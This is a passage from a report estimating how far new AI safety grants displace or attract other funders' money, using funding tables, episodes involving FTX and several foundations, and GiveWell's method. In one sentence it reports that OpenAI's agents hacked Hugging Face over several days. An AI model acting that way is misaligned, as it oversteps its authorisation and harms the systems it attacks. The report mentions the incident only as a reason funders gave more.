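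A cut could also do more harm than an equal rise does good, because private research often relies on things that only governments pay for at scale, such as telescopes, Antarctic stations and long-running public datasets. If the government closes an observatory, a foundation's grant to an astronomer who uses it loses much of its value, and the foundation may put its money into another field. Temporary cuts to single programmes, like those Babina and colleagues studied, leave most of these shared facilities in place.

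## The record of AI safety funding, 2022 to 2026

Nobody appears to have estimated a displacement rate for AI safety funding. The field has about a dozen large funders, which publish totals irregularly, whereas economists who study American universities have grant records for thousands of departments. The evidence for AI safety consists of a rough list of who gives what and a few episodes in which a funder entered the field, left it or attached a condition to its money.

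### Who pays

The most complete list of AI safety funders is Manifund's, updated on 1 November 2026. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is at the top. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected 2026, $ million | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
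| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | its own plan |
| OpenAI Foundation (owns a large stake in OpenAI) | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy (advises large donors) | 60 | 200 | target on a hiring page since taken down |
| Macroscopic (Swiss non-profit) | 30 | 100 | upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation (pools money from over a dozen donors) | not listed | 100 | target in a job advertisement |
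| Survival and Flourishing Fund (runs grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn) | 35 | 64 | grants recommended |
| Lightcone Commons (joint funding rounds) | 0 | 45 | forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences (Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation) | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| Four smaller funders, including Manifund | 7 | 33 | mostly extrapolations |
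| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Coefficient accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. The size of the fall depends on other funders meeting their targets. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising over $130 million of grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them. If it gives only that much and Longview only repeats its 2025 figure, the 2026 total is $1,592 million and Coefficient's share is 63%.

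Some of the money appears twice in Manifund's list. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants, and BlueDot's own grants are listed separately. Longview mostly recommends grants to donors, who may also give through another fund in the table. Manifund thinks these overlaps don't change the overall picture much. But they hide some concentration, because Moskovitz also put $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and tentatively offered about $5 million to Lightcone Commons. Adding those sums to Coefficient's raises the share that comes mainly from one couple to about 56%.

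The totals also combine different kinds of spending. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical safety, security and training of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and says they are on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. Manifund's higher 2025 figure includes an $85 million fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Some commitments also cover several years. Coefficient's $68 million for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covers three years, so part of the 2026 increase is money that grantees will spend in 2027 and 2028.

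### Government and company money

The table doesn't include government programmes. The Alignment Project, the pooled fund of the UK AI Security Institute, has over £27 million. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, but no published figures show what each gave, so it is unclear whether public money attracted the companies' contributions or replaced funding they would have provided. In the United States, two federal research agencies run AI Forge, which funds university work on understanding and controlling AI systems. Its current awards are about $1.5 million each for one year.

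No AI company appears to publish a yearly dollar figure for its safety research, so there is no company total to compare with the table. The nearest figure is a share of computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company divides its computing power. About 6% of what it used for AI research in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic called its figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*.

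Converting the 6% to dollars requires guessing how much of Anthropic's spending goes to research. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Epoch AI). If half of that went to research, safety's 6% would be $300 million a quarter, or $1.2 billion a year, which is more than Coefficient plans to give. If a quarter of it went to research, safety would get $600 million a year. Neither figure includes salaries. In the draft prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it spends on safety, but it does acknowledge that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

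Because of this gap, outsiders would have no way of noticing if a company did less of its own testing for dangerous behaviour after foundations paid an outside laboratory to do it. They could just as easily credit foundations with growth in safety work that would have happened anyway. At the growth rate in You's title, a company that kept safety at a constant 6% of its computing would quadruple its safety computing every year.

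### When FTX's money disappeared

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. In less than a year, its founder's foundation had promised well over $100 million to several causes, including AI safety, and those promises became worthless. Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups that had lost FTX money, but warned that it would have to be more selective because more groups were now competing for its budget.

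FTX's collapse is the closest thing in the record to a natural experiment, because the fraud had nothing to do with the merits of AI safety research. If other funders had replaced the lost money, that would suggest that FTX had been displacing them. But two other changes make the effect of FTX's exit hard to isolate. The remaining funders had less money, since cryptocurrency prices fell sharply and Meta, the source of Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, lost about two thirds of its market value in 2022. Then, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave funders a new reason to care about AI.

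The figures for the following years show no large increase in giving to fill the gap, at least among the smaller funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund, which backed many individual researchers, continued to give $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024.

### Tallinn and Moskovitz in the same round

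The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers a cleaner before-and-after comparison. Its evaluators recommend grants and wealthy funders pay for them. In 2025 Jaan Tallinn was the only funder and the recommended grants came to $34.33 million, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). In 2026 Moskovitz joined the main round.

| Main round | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
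| Tallinn | $34.33 million | $34.10 million |
| Moskovitz | 0 | $29.03 million |
| Total | $34.33 million | $63.13 million |

Tallinn's contribution fell by $0.23 million when $29.03 million of new money arrived, a displacement rate of 0.01. That rate is unreliable because the field had more to fund in 2026, and Tallinn might have given far more than $34 million if he had been the only funder. The organisers had expected the whole round to distribute $14 million to $28 million, and his contribution alone exceeded that. It is also unclear what Moskovitz would otherwise have done with his $29 million. If he would have given it to AI safety through Coefficient, his contribution to the round didn't increase the field's total funding.

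The joint round to which Tallinn pledged $10 million if others matched it is run by Lightcone Commons, a platform that lets several funders use the same evaluators and split the cost of a grant. The launch announcement listed these tentative pledges:

| Funder | Tentative pledge |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn, on condition | $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | over $3 million and over $2 million |
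| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2 million |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | about $2 million |
| Two smaller donors | about $0.3 million |

The others' pledges total about $14.3 million, so they had already met the condition on paper when it became public. Without Moskovitz they would have had $9.3 million, just short of it. If Tallinn would otherwise have kept his $10 million, Moskovitz's $5 million secured it, and its displacement rate was −2. If Tallinn would have given the same $10 million to the same groups through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the rate was 0. The evidence from mailed appeals with lead gifts is a poor guide to which is true, because large funders can negotiate.

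Some of the matching money was not new either. The Long-Term Future Fund, which was closing, used the round to spend its remaining money on existing applicants. By November Lightcone Commons expected to grant about $45 million, up from an original forecast of $15 million to $25 million. It no longer publishes most funders' contributions, so outsiders can't tell who supplied the extra money or whether Tallinn's condition helped attract it.

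### Funders that withdrew

Some funders shrank while Coefficient was growing, which is what crowding out would look like. The clearest case among the companies is the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started the fund in late 2023 with several philanthropic partners, including Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, and it had over $10 million. Its latest cohort of 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals, shared more than $5 million, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund has announced no grants in 2026, and the Forum says it will use the remaining money for narrow projects on urgent problems.

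Displacement probably isn't the reason. The Meridian Institute, which ran the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum had to take over. Three of the four companies also back the Alignment Project, and the fourth, Google, is helping to fund a separate call for research on the safety of interacting AI systems, worth up to $10 million across all its funders. The companies may simply have moved money between programmes, and the sums are tiny next to their budgets.

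The Long-Term Future Fund's recorded grants fell from over $5 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025, the year Coefficient more than doubled its giving. The fund's managers blamed its closure partly on institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but that funding doesn't seem to have materialised. The foundation may have concluded that others had the field covered or changed its mind for other reasons, but nobody has said which.

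FAR.AI shows the same problem at a single recipient. The laboratory announced over $30 million of commitments for 2025 from five sources, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Frontier Model Forum's fund. Some of these sources overlap. Tallinn paid for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round and also backed the Forum's fund, and Schmidt Sciences gave both directly and through the Forum's fund. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the laboratory described the commitments as a vote of confidence from a diverse group, but it is still raising money and has an incentive to present them that way. It didn't publish how much came from each source. Estimating displacement would require those amounts, as well as what each funder would have given without the others.

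### Coefficient's case for more donors

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) says that Coefficient can typically recommend grants to outside donors that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, meaning the least promising ones that Good Ventures still funds. This claim bears directly on displacement, but the range is a judgement, given without a calculation. Coefficient also has an interest in the claim, since it uses the article to invite anyone giving at least $250,000 a year to use its advice.

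Good Ventures has about $10 billion, and Moskovitz has another $11 billion of his own, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. A funder that rich would normally make any grant five times as good as its marginal one, so when it passes one up, something other than money must be stopping it. Coefficient's explanations mostly fit this. Good Ventures declines some grants that Coefficient would make, such as those to certain conservative groups working on AI policy. Policy groups also need backers who suit their audience, so a group that lobbies in Europe gains from European money. Finally, Coefficient misses some opportunities. It admits that it was slow to expand its technical safety grants, and says it is glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of that work.

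In all these cases displacement should be low, because Coefficient wasn't going to pay. Its other argument, that the whole field has too little money, doesn't imply this. The 2-to-5 figure applies only to grants that Coefficient would recommend, so a donor can't assume it holds for a well-known laboratory that Coefficient already supports generously.

Coefficient also describes how outside money could increase its own giving. Many of its top grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any one funder. Suppose a policy group accepts no more than half its income from Coefficient. It receives $3 million from others and $3 million from Coefficient, which is willing to give more. If a new donor gives $1 million, the group can accept another $1 million from Coefficient, a displacement rate of −1. Coefficient calls this an implicit match and has occasionally offered formal one-to-one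 matches. Conversely, if a $1 million donor leaves, the group must also give up $1 million from Coefficient, losing $2 million in total.

Whether the field gains that second million depends on what Coefficient Giving would otherwise have done with it. In 2026 Coefficient Giving said that staff time was the main limit on scaling its impact. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there when it was still Open Philanthropy, had earlier written that a shortage of grantmaking capacity had held the work back too much, but also that he and his colleagues had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. When Coefficient Giving asked for technical safety proposals in early 2025, it expected to spend about $40 million and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough.

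Suppose a grantmaker has time to assess 20 groups a year and gives each $2 million. An outside donor funds one of them before she gets to it. If a good 21st group is waiting, she spends the saved time on that one and the field's displacement rate is 0. If there isn't one, the $2 million goes unspent and the rate is 1, at least for that year. Favaloro's remark about the shortage of good projects points to the second case. Coefficient now says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages grantees to pay higher salaries to compete for talent. Some of the new money may therefore go to higher pay for the same researchers, as Goolsbee found for American science.

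A good group can also be short of money for more ordinary reasons. Coefficient may have renewed the group's grant recently and not yet had time to review its new plans, or it may think the extra spending would be useful, but not quite useful enough to fund. An outside donor who sees the gap can't easily tell which reason explains it.

### One dominant funder or several

If one couple provides most of a field's funding, a few grantmakers can decide whether an organisation survives. People who advise large donors have argued that the field would be better off with two funders of Coefficient's size than with one twice as big. Grantees turned down by one could apply to the other, and a scandal or a fall in one fortune, like the collapse that hurt FTX's grantees, would do less damage. Different funders might also suit different grants, since judging a request for $100 million takes different skills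 from judging one for $100,000. These advisers would gain from donors who want help setting up something new, but Coefficient itself makes part of the same argument against its own dominance when it asks others to correct its blind spots.

The arguments against a second large funder are mostly practical. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so the new funder might recruit them from the first, and it would probably make worse grants for some years. Two funders can also pay for the same thing by accident, or each wait for the other to pay. Some projects in the field could do harm, and having more funders raises the chance that a bad one goes ahead, because a single optimistic funder can pay for a project that nine others have turned down. The usual remedy is for funders to share information, which Lightcone Commons makes easier.

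A larger number of funders may still support the same few organisations. In *The Flood* (July 2026), Leicht warned that American AI safety policy has only a handful of advocacy organisations that can absorb large sums. He argues that if newly rich employees of AI companies all give to these few, the money could provoke a political backlash. Funders with the same short list are also the most likely to displace each other's money.

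### Why everybody gave more at once

In Manifund's table, Coefficient's giving rises by $591 million between 2025 and 2026, and all other funders' giving rises by $695 million. Simply comparing the two would give a displacement rate of −1.18. This is an extreme case of the common-cause problem from the start of this report, because at least three things pushed all the funders in the same direction.

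Fear is the most obvious shared cause. Coefficient attributes its urgency to rapid progress in AI capabilities and to forecasts that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and other funders read the same forecasts. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days. In September the AI training company Mercor launched a $5 million safety fund whose interests include escapes from test environments. Tallinn is backing a prize of $5 million to $20 million that is meant to pay for inspections that look for the same danger. The new money followed the incident, and it probably would have come even if Coefficient had given nothing.

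The supply of good projects also grew. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) reports that when he evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, he struggled to find worthy ones in 2021, found plenty in 2024, and saw more than the fund could support in 2025. Coefficient may have contributed to this, since it had paid to train researchers and start organisations for years. If so, part of the increase in funding is crowding in with a long delay, but it can't be separated from the rest using the totals.

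The third cause is donors' wealth. The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth comes from OpenAI's valuation, accounts for $250 million of the $695 million increase. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily invested in AI companies. Chen runs Manifund and has no inside knowledge of their portfolios, but Moskovitz's 2021 investment in Anthropic is public. It was worth an estimated $500 million by late 2025, and he and Tuna have moved it to a non-profit vehicle so that any large return goes to philanthropy.

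Donors who expect more money to arrive may change when they give, which makes crowding out harder to measure. Coefficient says it is scaling up partly because it expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be ready for them. Individual donors have reasoned similarly. *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published by Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, describes one who decided that his own dollars were worth more now if a lot of money was about to reach the charities he cared about. Suppose a foundation planned to give $500 million a year for four years but instead gives $1 billion, $500 million, $250 million and $250 million. The total is still $2 billion, but the first year alone would look like crowding in and the last two like crowding out.

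The expected increase in donations from AI wealth is now closer. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that this wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. It has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. How much of this will go to AI safety is unknown. Chen asked a group of people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and one guessed above 10%. A crash like that would shrink several safety funders' budgets in the same year, and anyone comparing their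 totals might wrongly conclude that one funder's withdrawal had driven the others away.

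## Which estimates carry over to AI safety

The funding totals for AI safety can't be used to separate one funder's reaction to another from the effects of events that moved all funders at once, so a displacement rate for the field has to be borrowed from another setting and adjusted. The ranges given here are this report's own judgement and don't come from any study. "Moderate confidence" means about a 70% chance that the average rate lies in the range, and "low confidence" means about a 50% chance.

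### Government grants and small donors

The best match for a government award in AI safety is a grant from the UK lottery competition. Andreoni, Payne and Smith found three-year crowding-out rates of 0.12 to 0.20 among the smallest charities in that competition. Lottery grants mostly paid for separate new projects, as research awards usually do. The much higher rates from American and Canadian tax returns are a poorer guide because they may largely reflect charities cutting their fundraising, and few AI safety groups seem to have much fundraising to cut.

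The donors also differ. A charity with a lottery grant may have hundreds of supporters who never hear about the grant. AI safety has fewer small donors, and many of them probably follow the field closely enough to notice when a group no longer needs their money, which raises displacement. But many recipients are young, short of cash and growing so fast that one grant seldom fills their budget for long, which lowers displacement.

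These donors can't withdraw more than they give. Suppose a laboratory receives $60,000 a year from individuals and wins $1.5 million, about the size of a current award from the American government's AI Forge programme. If every individual stopped giving, the displacement rate that year would be only 0.04. The rate can be high only at a group that depends mainly on small gifts and wins a small grant. A plausible range is 0 to 0.3 for the recipient and 0 to 0.2 for the field. The field's range is lower because some donors who withdraw will give to another safety group. Confidence in these ranges is moderate and rests mostly on the limit on what small donors can withdraw.

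### Government programmes and large foundations

Canadian tax returns are the most useful source here because they list foundation money separately. They show that foundations and other charities give a charity 15 to 36 cents less for each dollar it receives in government grants. Andreoni and Payne assumed that the money they held back would go to another charity.

The foundation's money also has to stay within AI safety. A foundation with a fixed AI safety budget would probably keep it there, but one that supports a dozen causes might not.

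Evidence from American universities suggests slight crowding in. In Lanahan and colleagues' data on life-science departments, outside funders added 8 to 10 cents for each extra federal dollar.

Neither setting closely resembles AI safety. The Canadian charities were small, and foundations supplied a minority of their private money. In AI safety, about a dozen large funders supply most of many groups' income and often know each other's plans, so they have more to withdraw and are more likely to notice a government award. But they overlap less with governments, which mostly fund university research through formal calls and can't easily pay for policy advocacy or a two-person start-up. Foundation and government budgets are both growing, so a foundation has less reason to treat a government award as a chance to save money. The crowding-out rate is probably between 0 and 0.5 for the recipient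 and between −0.1 and 0.2 for the field, but confidence in both ranges is low.

When a foundation gives money to a government programme, the risk is instead that the ministry will cut its own contribution. Jaag's model implies a high displacement rate for any service that takes a small share of a fixed budget, while Heutel found no statistically significant effect of private gifts on government grants. These two results are too little evidence to support a range for the displacement rate.

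### One large donor and another

Data from mailed appeals and tax returns provide little evidence about how two foundations react to each other. GiveWell's practice is more relevant because GiveWell advises very large donors and has explained how it responds to other people's gifts.

In 2014 a donor told GiveWell of a plan to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), a deworming charity. GiveWell was advising Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, and thought SCI could use at most $6.3 million. The donor put the maximum at $8.3 million. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes three possible outcomes.

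| What GiveWell does | SCI's total | Displacement rate of the $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| takes full account of the gift | about $6.3 million | 1 |
| doesn't learn of the gift until its own grants are final | about $7.3 million | 0 |
| sets a target halfway between | about $6.8 million | 0.5 |

GiveWell chose the midpoint. It thought that full use of the information would be antagonistic and would teach donors to hide their plans.

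The informed donor in the first row fills a budget gap. It pays the difference between what it wants a laboratory to have and what others give, so each new dollar from someone else reduces its grant by a dollar. This requires that the large donor knows about the other gift, decides after it and would otherwise have given at least as much. Coefficient Giving probably meets all three conditions at many of the groups it supports.

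The field loses nothing if the large donor gives the freed money to another group in the field. In an example from GiveWell (2021), someone gives $50 to a vitamin A programme that GiveWell was going to fund in full, so GiveWell moves $50 of its own money to malaria nets, the next most cost-effective option. This works only if GiveWell spends its whole budget either way and the net programme can still use another $50.

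AI safety has fewer large donors than global health, and much less is known about how much its groups could usefully spend. The budget for distributing bed nets depends on their price and the number of people to cover, whereas a research laboratory's budget depends on whom it can hire. Even for health charities, GiveWell described the effect of one year's gifts on the next year's grants as indirect and rough, because situations change so much from year to year. This is even more true of a field that triples its funding in a year, so a gift there is less likely to reduce other funders' grants by exactly the same amount.

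Policy work is a partial exception, because a policy group needs funders who suit its audience. A large American foundation can't fully replace a European or right-of-centre donor, so it has less reason to withdraw its funding when such a donor starts giving.

When a large donor already funds a group, each new dollar given to the group probably displaces between $0.50 and $0.95 of its other funding. Confidence in this range is low, because the only comparison from AI safety is unreliable and suggests almost no displacement. In that case, Tallinn's giving barely changed when Moskovitz joined the same grant round. If the large donor has declined or overlooked a group, or will fund only a share of its income, the effect of a new dollar is more likely to be between displacing $0.20 of other funding and attracting an extra $0.50.

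### How GiveWell prices other funders' reactions

GiveWell's correction for what freed money achieves in its new use comes down to two numbers. Let p be the chance that another funder would have paid the whole cost, and v the value of that funder's freed dollar compared with a dollar spent on the programme. In simplified form, a dollar given to the programme is then worth

1 − p(1 − v)

of what it seems to be worth. For seasonal malaria treatment, with GiveWell's v of 0.14 for the Global Fund, a dollar is worth 83 cents in Sokoto, where p is 0.2, and 44 cents in Togo, where p is 0.65. On this arithmetic, the other funders alone make Sokoto look 1.9 times as good as Togo. GiveWell's full estimates differ by a factor of 2.7, so other differences between the two places account for the rest.

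The value of freed money also depends on which funder it comes from. GiveWell assumes that a displaced dollar does about twice as much good as a cash transfer if it comes from Gavi, which funds vaccines, and about 4.5 times as much if it comes from the Global Fund.

The adjustment can also raise a charity's rating. When GiveWell introduced the method in 2017, it rated SCI twice as cost-effective as it did when all costs counted equally. Governments and drug companies bore about 60% of the cost of SCI's programmes, and GiveWell thought they would otherwise have used most of those resources less well. The Against Malaria Foundation's rating fell by a fifth, because GiveWell thought there was only a 40% chance that the foundation's marginal net distribution would otherwise go unfunded. The other charities' ratings were between these two.

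The same formula works for AI safety, although the inputs are guesses. If a donor gives to a laboratory that Coefficient Giving had an 80% chance of funding, and the freed money does half as much good elsewhere, each dollar is worth 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 cents. At a policy group that limits Coefficient to half its income, each outside dollar brings in a second from Coefficient. If that second dollar would have done half as much good elsewhere, the gift is worth $1 + $0.50, or $1.50. A donor who counted the match in full would value the gift at $2.

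GiveWell uses estimates of deaths averted to help it choose v, but AI safety has no common measure of results. Coefficient claims that outside donors can find grants 2 to 5 times as good as Good Ventures' marginal ones, which would imply a v of 0.2 to 0.5. That range is a poor guide because many of those grants are ones Good Ventures would not have made, so p is close to 0 and v hardly matters.

### When freed money has to wait

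Coefficient Giving is short of staff time, not money, so when another funder's grant saves it a dollar, that dollar may sit unspent. Until a grantmaker finds a use for it, the displacement rate for the whole field is close to the rate for the recipient.

The effect of an outside gift then depends on whether it saves Coefficient staff time. If Coefficient has already investigated a laboratory and planned to renew its grant, a gift to that laboratory saves Coefficient money, which it has plenty of, but hardly any time. If the gift goes to a group that Coefficient has never assessed, and the donor's own advisers vetted it, the field gains something that Coefficient's money alone could not have bought that year. A staff shortage therefore raises the displacement rate for gifts to grantees Coefficient knows well and lowers it for gifts to unfamiliar ones.

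The shortage may ease because Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and Coefficient Giving approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. But faster renewals mean that a gift to an existing grantee saves even less time.

If funders delay spending the freed money, it can still reach the field later, but it may be worth less by then. Coefficient Giving argues that resources organisations receive today are worth more than resources that arrive in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. If a dollar in two years were worth 70 cents today, the field would lose 30% of the freed money's value from a two-year delay, even though the displacement rate, measured in dollars over three years, would be 0.

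### A $10 million gift over one year and three

Large funders can promise not to react to other donors by "splitting", which means paying a fixed share of a group's funding gap and leaving the rest to others. In notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), the economist S. Nageeb Ali called this a defensible solution, partly because it doesn't discourage other donors from giving. But the promise covers only one year. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) points out that a gift that reduces this year's gap can also reduce next year's, in which case the large funder pays less next year. If gaps carry over perfectly, displacement could eventually approach 100%.

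Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a laboratory that a large funder also supports. The laboratory uses the money to start work early that the large funder would have paid for later, so any part of the donation that the funder doesn't offset this year reduces the laboratory's funding gap next year. Each year the funder cuts its grants to the laboratory by a fixed share of the part of the donation it hasn't yet offset. It gives half of the freed money it hasn't yet spent to other AI safety groups and holds the other half until someone assesses more applicants.

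If the fixed share is 50%, the funder withdraws $5 million in the first year, $2.5 million in the second and $1.25 million in the third, a total of $8.75 million. Of this freed money, $2.5 million is unspent at the end of the first year and $1.88 million at the end of the third. The table gives the displacement rates for three shares.

| Share of the surplus withdrawn each year | Laboratory, one year | Laboratory, three years | Field, one year | Field, three years |
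|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.14 |

After three years, the laboratory has kept $5.1 million, $1.25 million or $10,000 of the gift, depending on the share withdrawn. The field has still gained between $8.1 million and $8.7 million in every case, because most of the money withdrawn from the laboratory has gone to other groups.

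The field's result depends almost entirely on the assumption about re-granting. If the large funder gave none of the freed money to other AI safety groups within three years, the field's rates would equal the laboratory's, and the $10 million would add between almost nothing and $5.1 million. The laboratory's result depends on the carry-over. If the laboratory spent the gift on work the large funder would never have supported, the funder would have no reason to make later cuts, and the laboratory's three-year rate would stay near its one-year rate.

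For gifts to groups that a large donor already supports, a field-level rate of 0.1 to 0.5 in the first year and 0 to 0.3 over three years seems reasonable, again with low confidence. For gifts to groups that the large donor has declined or not yet assessed, the range is −0.3 to 0.1.

### Outside research and the companies' own

Moretti and colleagues found that private research rises by about 0.5% when government research rises by 1%. Applying that elasticity to AI gives absurd results. Suppose companies spend $500 billion a year on AI and outside funders spend $500 million on safety. If outside funding rose by 1%, or $5 million, the elasticity implies that companies would spend 0.5%, or $2.5 billion, more. Each outside dollar would draw in $500 of company spending.

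If we count only safety work on the company side, the same elasticity implies that Anthropic adds 16 to 32 cents per outside dollar. This estimate uses a rough guess of $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion a year for Anthropic's safety computing and the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects philanthropists to give in 2026. The method gives $500 or 16 cents depending on which spending we count, so we can't use it to predict how companies will react. It assumes that a company responds in proportion to its whole budget, but AI budgets depend on expected revenue and the supply of chips, which a safety grant hardly affects.

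Studies of grant competitions avoid this problem by comparing similar companies, and they suggest that large companies replace their own money with the subsidy. The Czech result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Large companies' total research spending fell by about 15% during the subsidised projects, but the margin of error ran from a 35% fall to a 12% rise. The subsidy was about 4% of the median large company's yearly research spending, so even if it had displaced nothing, the extra spending would have been too small for Bajgar and Srholec to detect.

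If a foundation paid a leading AI company directly for safety research, a displacement rate between 0.7 and 1 seems likely, with moderate confidence. The better reason to expect displacement is that a company with many projects can ask for money for one it was going to do anyway. A $10 million grant would also be only about a thousandth of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026.

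Most outside money goes to universities and non-profits, though, and their work could either replace the companies' own research or make it cheaper. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) come closest to showing which it does in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*. They studied publicly traded American companies between 1980 and 2015, and used the party make-up of congressional budget subcommittees to isolate changes in public science. They separated what universities produce into published knowledge, inventions and trained people. The table shows how companies' research changed after a large increase (one standard deviation) in each.

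| What universities produced more of | Companies' patents | Companies' scientific papers | Leading scientists employed by companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant patents | −51% | −33% | −8% |
| Relevant PhD dissertations | +53% | +22% | +9% |
| Journal papers | little change | little change | little change |

A programme that produced more patents and PhDs in these proportions would leave companies' patents and scientific staff roughly unchanged. *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation* also finds that universities influence companies mainly through their graduates and patents. Neither result can be converted into a displacement rate, because the changes in public science are measured in standard deviations, not dollars.

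Training programmes are the closest counterpart in AI safety to trained people, because they supply researchers whom companies can hire. Tests and software tools are the closest counterpart to inventions. Part of the harm from university inventions probably came from start-ups that used them to compete with established companies, whereas a free safety test doesn't take customers from anyone. Arora and colleagues also found that companies at the technological frontier, where the leading AI companies are, responded less to public inventions and gained more from trained people. Both points suggest less substitution in AI safety than the table implies. But unlike the companies in the study, the AI companies are growing several-fold a year and competing fiercely for the same few researchers, so some of what looks like crowding in would be a company hiring people away from the groups that philanthropists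 fund.

Free tools create another difficulty because a company can spend less on safety without doing less safety work. Suppose a company runs 10 tests a year at $100,000 each, and a foundation spends $1 million on software that cuts the cost to $20,000 per test. If the company still runs 10 tests, it spends $800,000 less, a first-year displacement rate of 0.8. If it runs 60 tests, six times as many, it spends $200,000 more, a rate of −0.2.

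How much company money a grant displaces also depends on the company's interest in the results. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021), which used data on 800,000 corporate publications, found that companies do more research when they use it in their own inventions and less when rivals use it. A company will therefore pay for work that makes its product more reliable for customers, and an outside grant for such work is likely to displace company money. It has less reason to pay for a published method that protects everybody's models equally, so a grant for that displaces little.

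### The case for crowding in

Supporters of outside funding argue that it draws companies into safety work by paying for things that all of them can use but no single company would build for the rest. Coefficient Giving cites several of its own grants as examples. It paid for Cybench, which tests whether an AI system can carry out cyberattacks, and LAB-Bench, which bears on biological risks, and testers now use both before companies release their models. It also funded the non-profit Redwood Research, which developed ways to keep an AI system from doing harm even if the system tries to get around them. The UK AI Security Institute now also works on this. Once an outside group has shown that a method works, a company may assign its own staff to it, much as Howell thought that prototypes funded by small grants persuaded investors. GiveWell finds it plausible that philanthropy does most good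 this way in global health, by demonstrating programmes that governments then take over.

Companies can use a tool without spending more, which weakens this argument. Several of them are already committed by their own safety rules to testing for dangerous abilities, so without Cybench they might have built something similar at their own expense. Coefficient also chose the examples from its own successes. The fast progress in AI that led philanthropists to fund these tests also gave companies a reason to test more. GiveWell leaves the takeover effect out of its calculations because it is so hard to model, and weighs it by judgement instead. It would be fairer to compare companies' effort on risks that have a free public test with their effort on risks that don't, but no company publishes the figures needed.

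The effect depends mainly on what the companies would have done otherwise. Crowding in seems most likely for trained researchers and for risky methods that companies would not have tried first. Displacement seems most likely for services that a company already needs, such as testing a model before release. The evidence doesn't show how these two effects compare in size, so it can't support a range narrower than −0.5 to 0.5, and confidence even in that range is low.

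### The ranges together

| Source of new money, and whose money it may displace | Closest evidence | Rate at the recipient | Rate in the field | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government grant; small donors | UK lottery grants | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.2 | moderate |
| Government grant; large foundations | Canadian tax returns | 0 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.2 | low |
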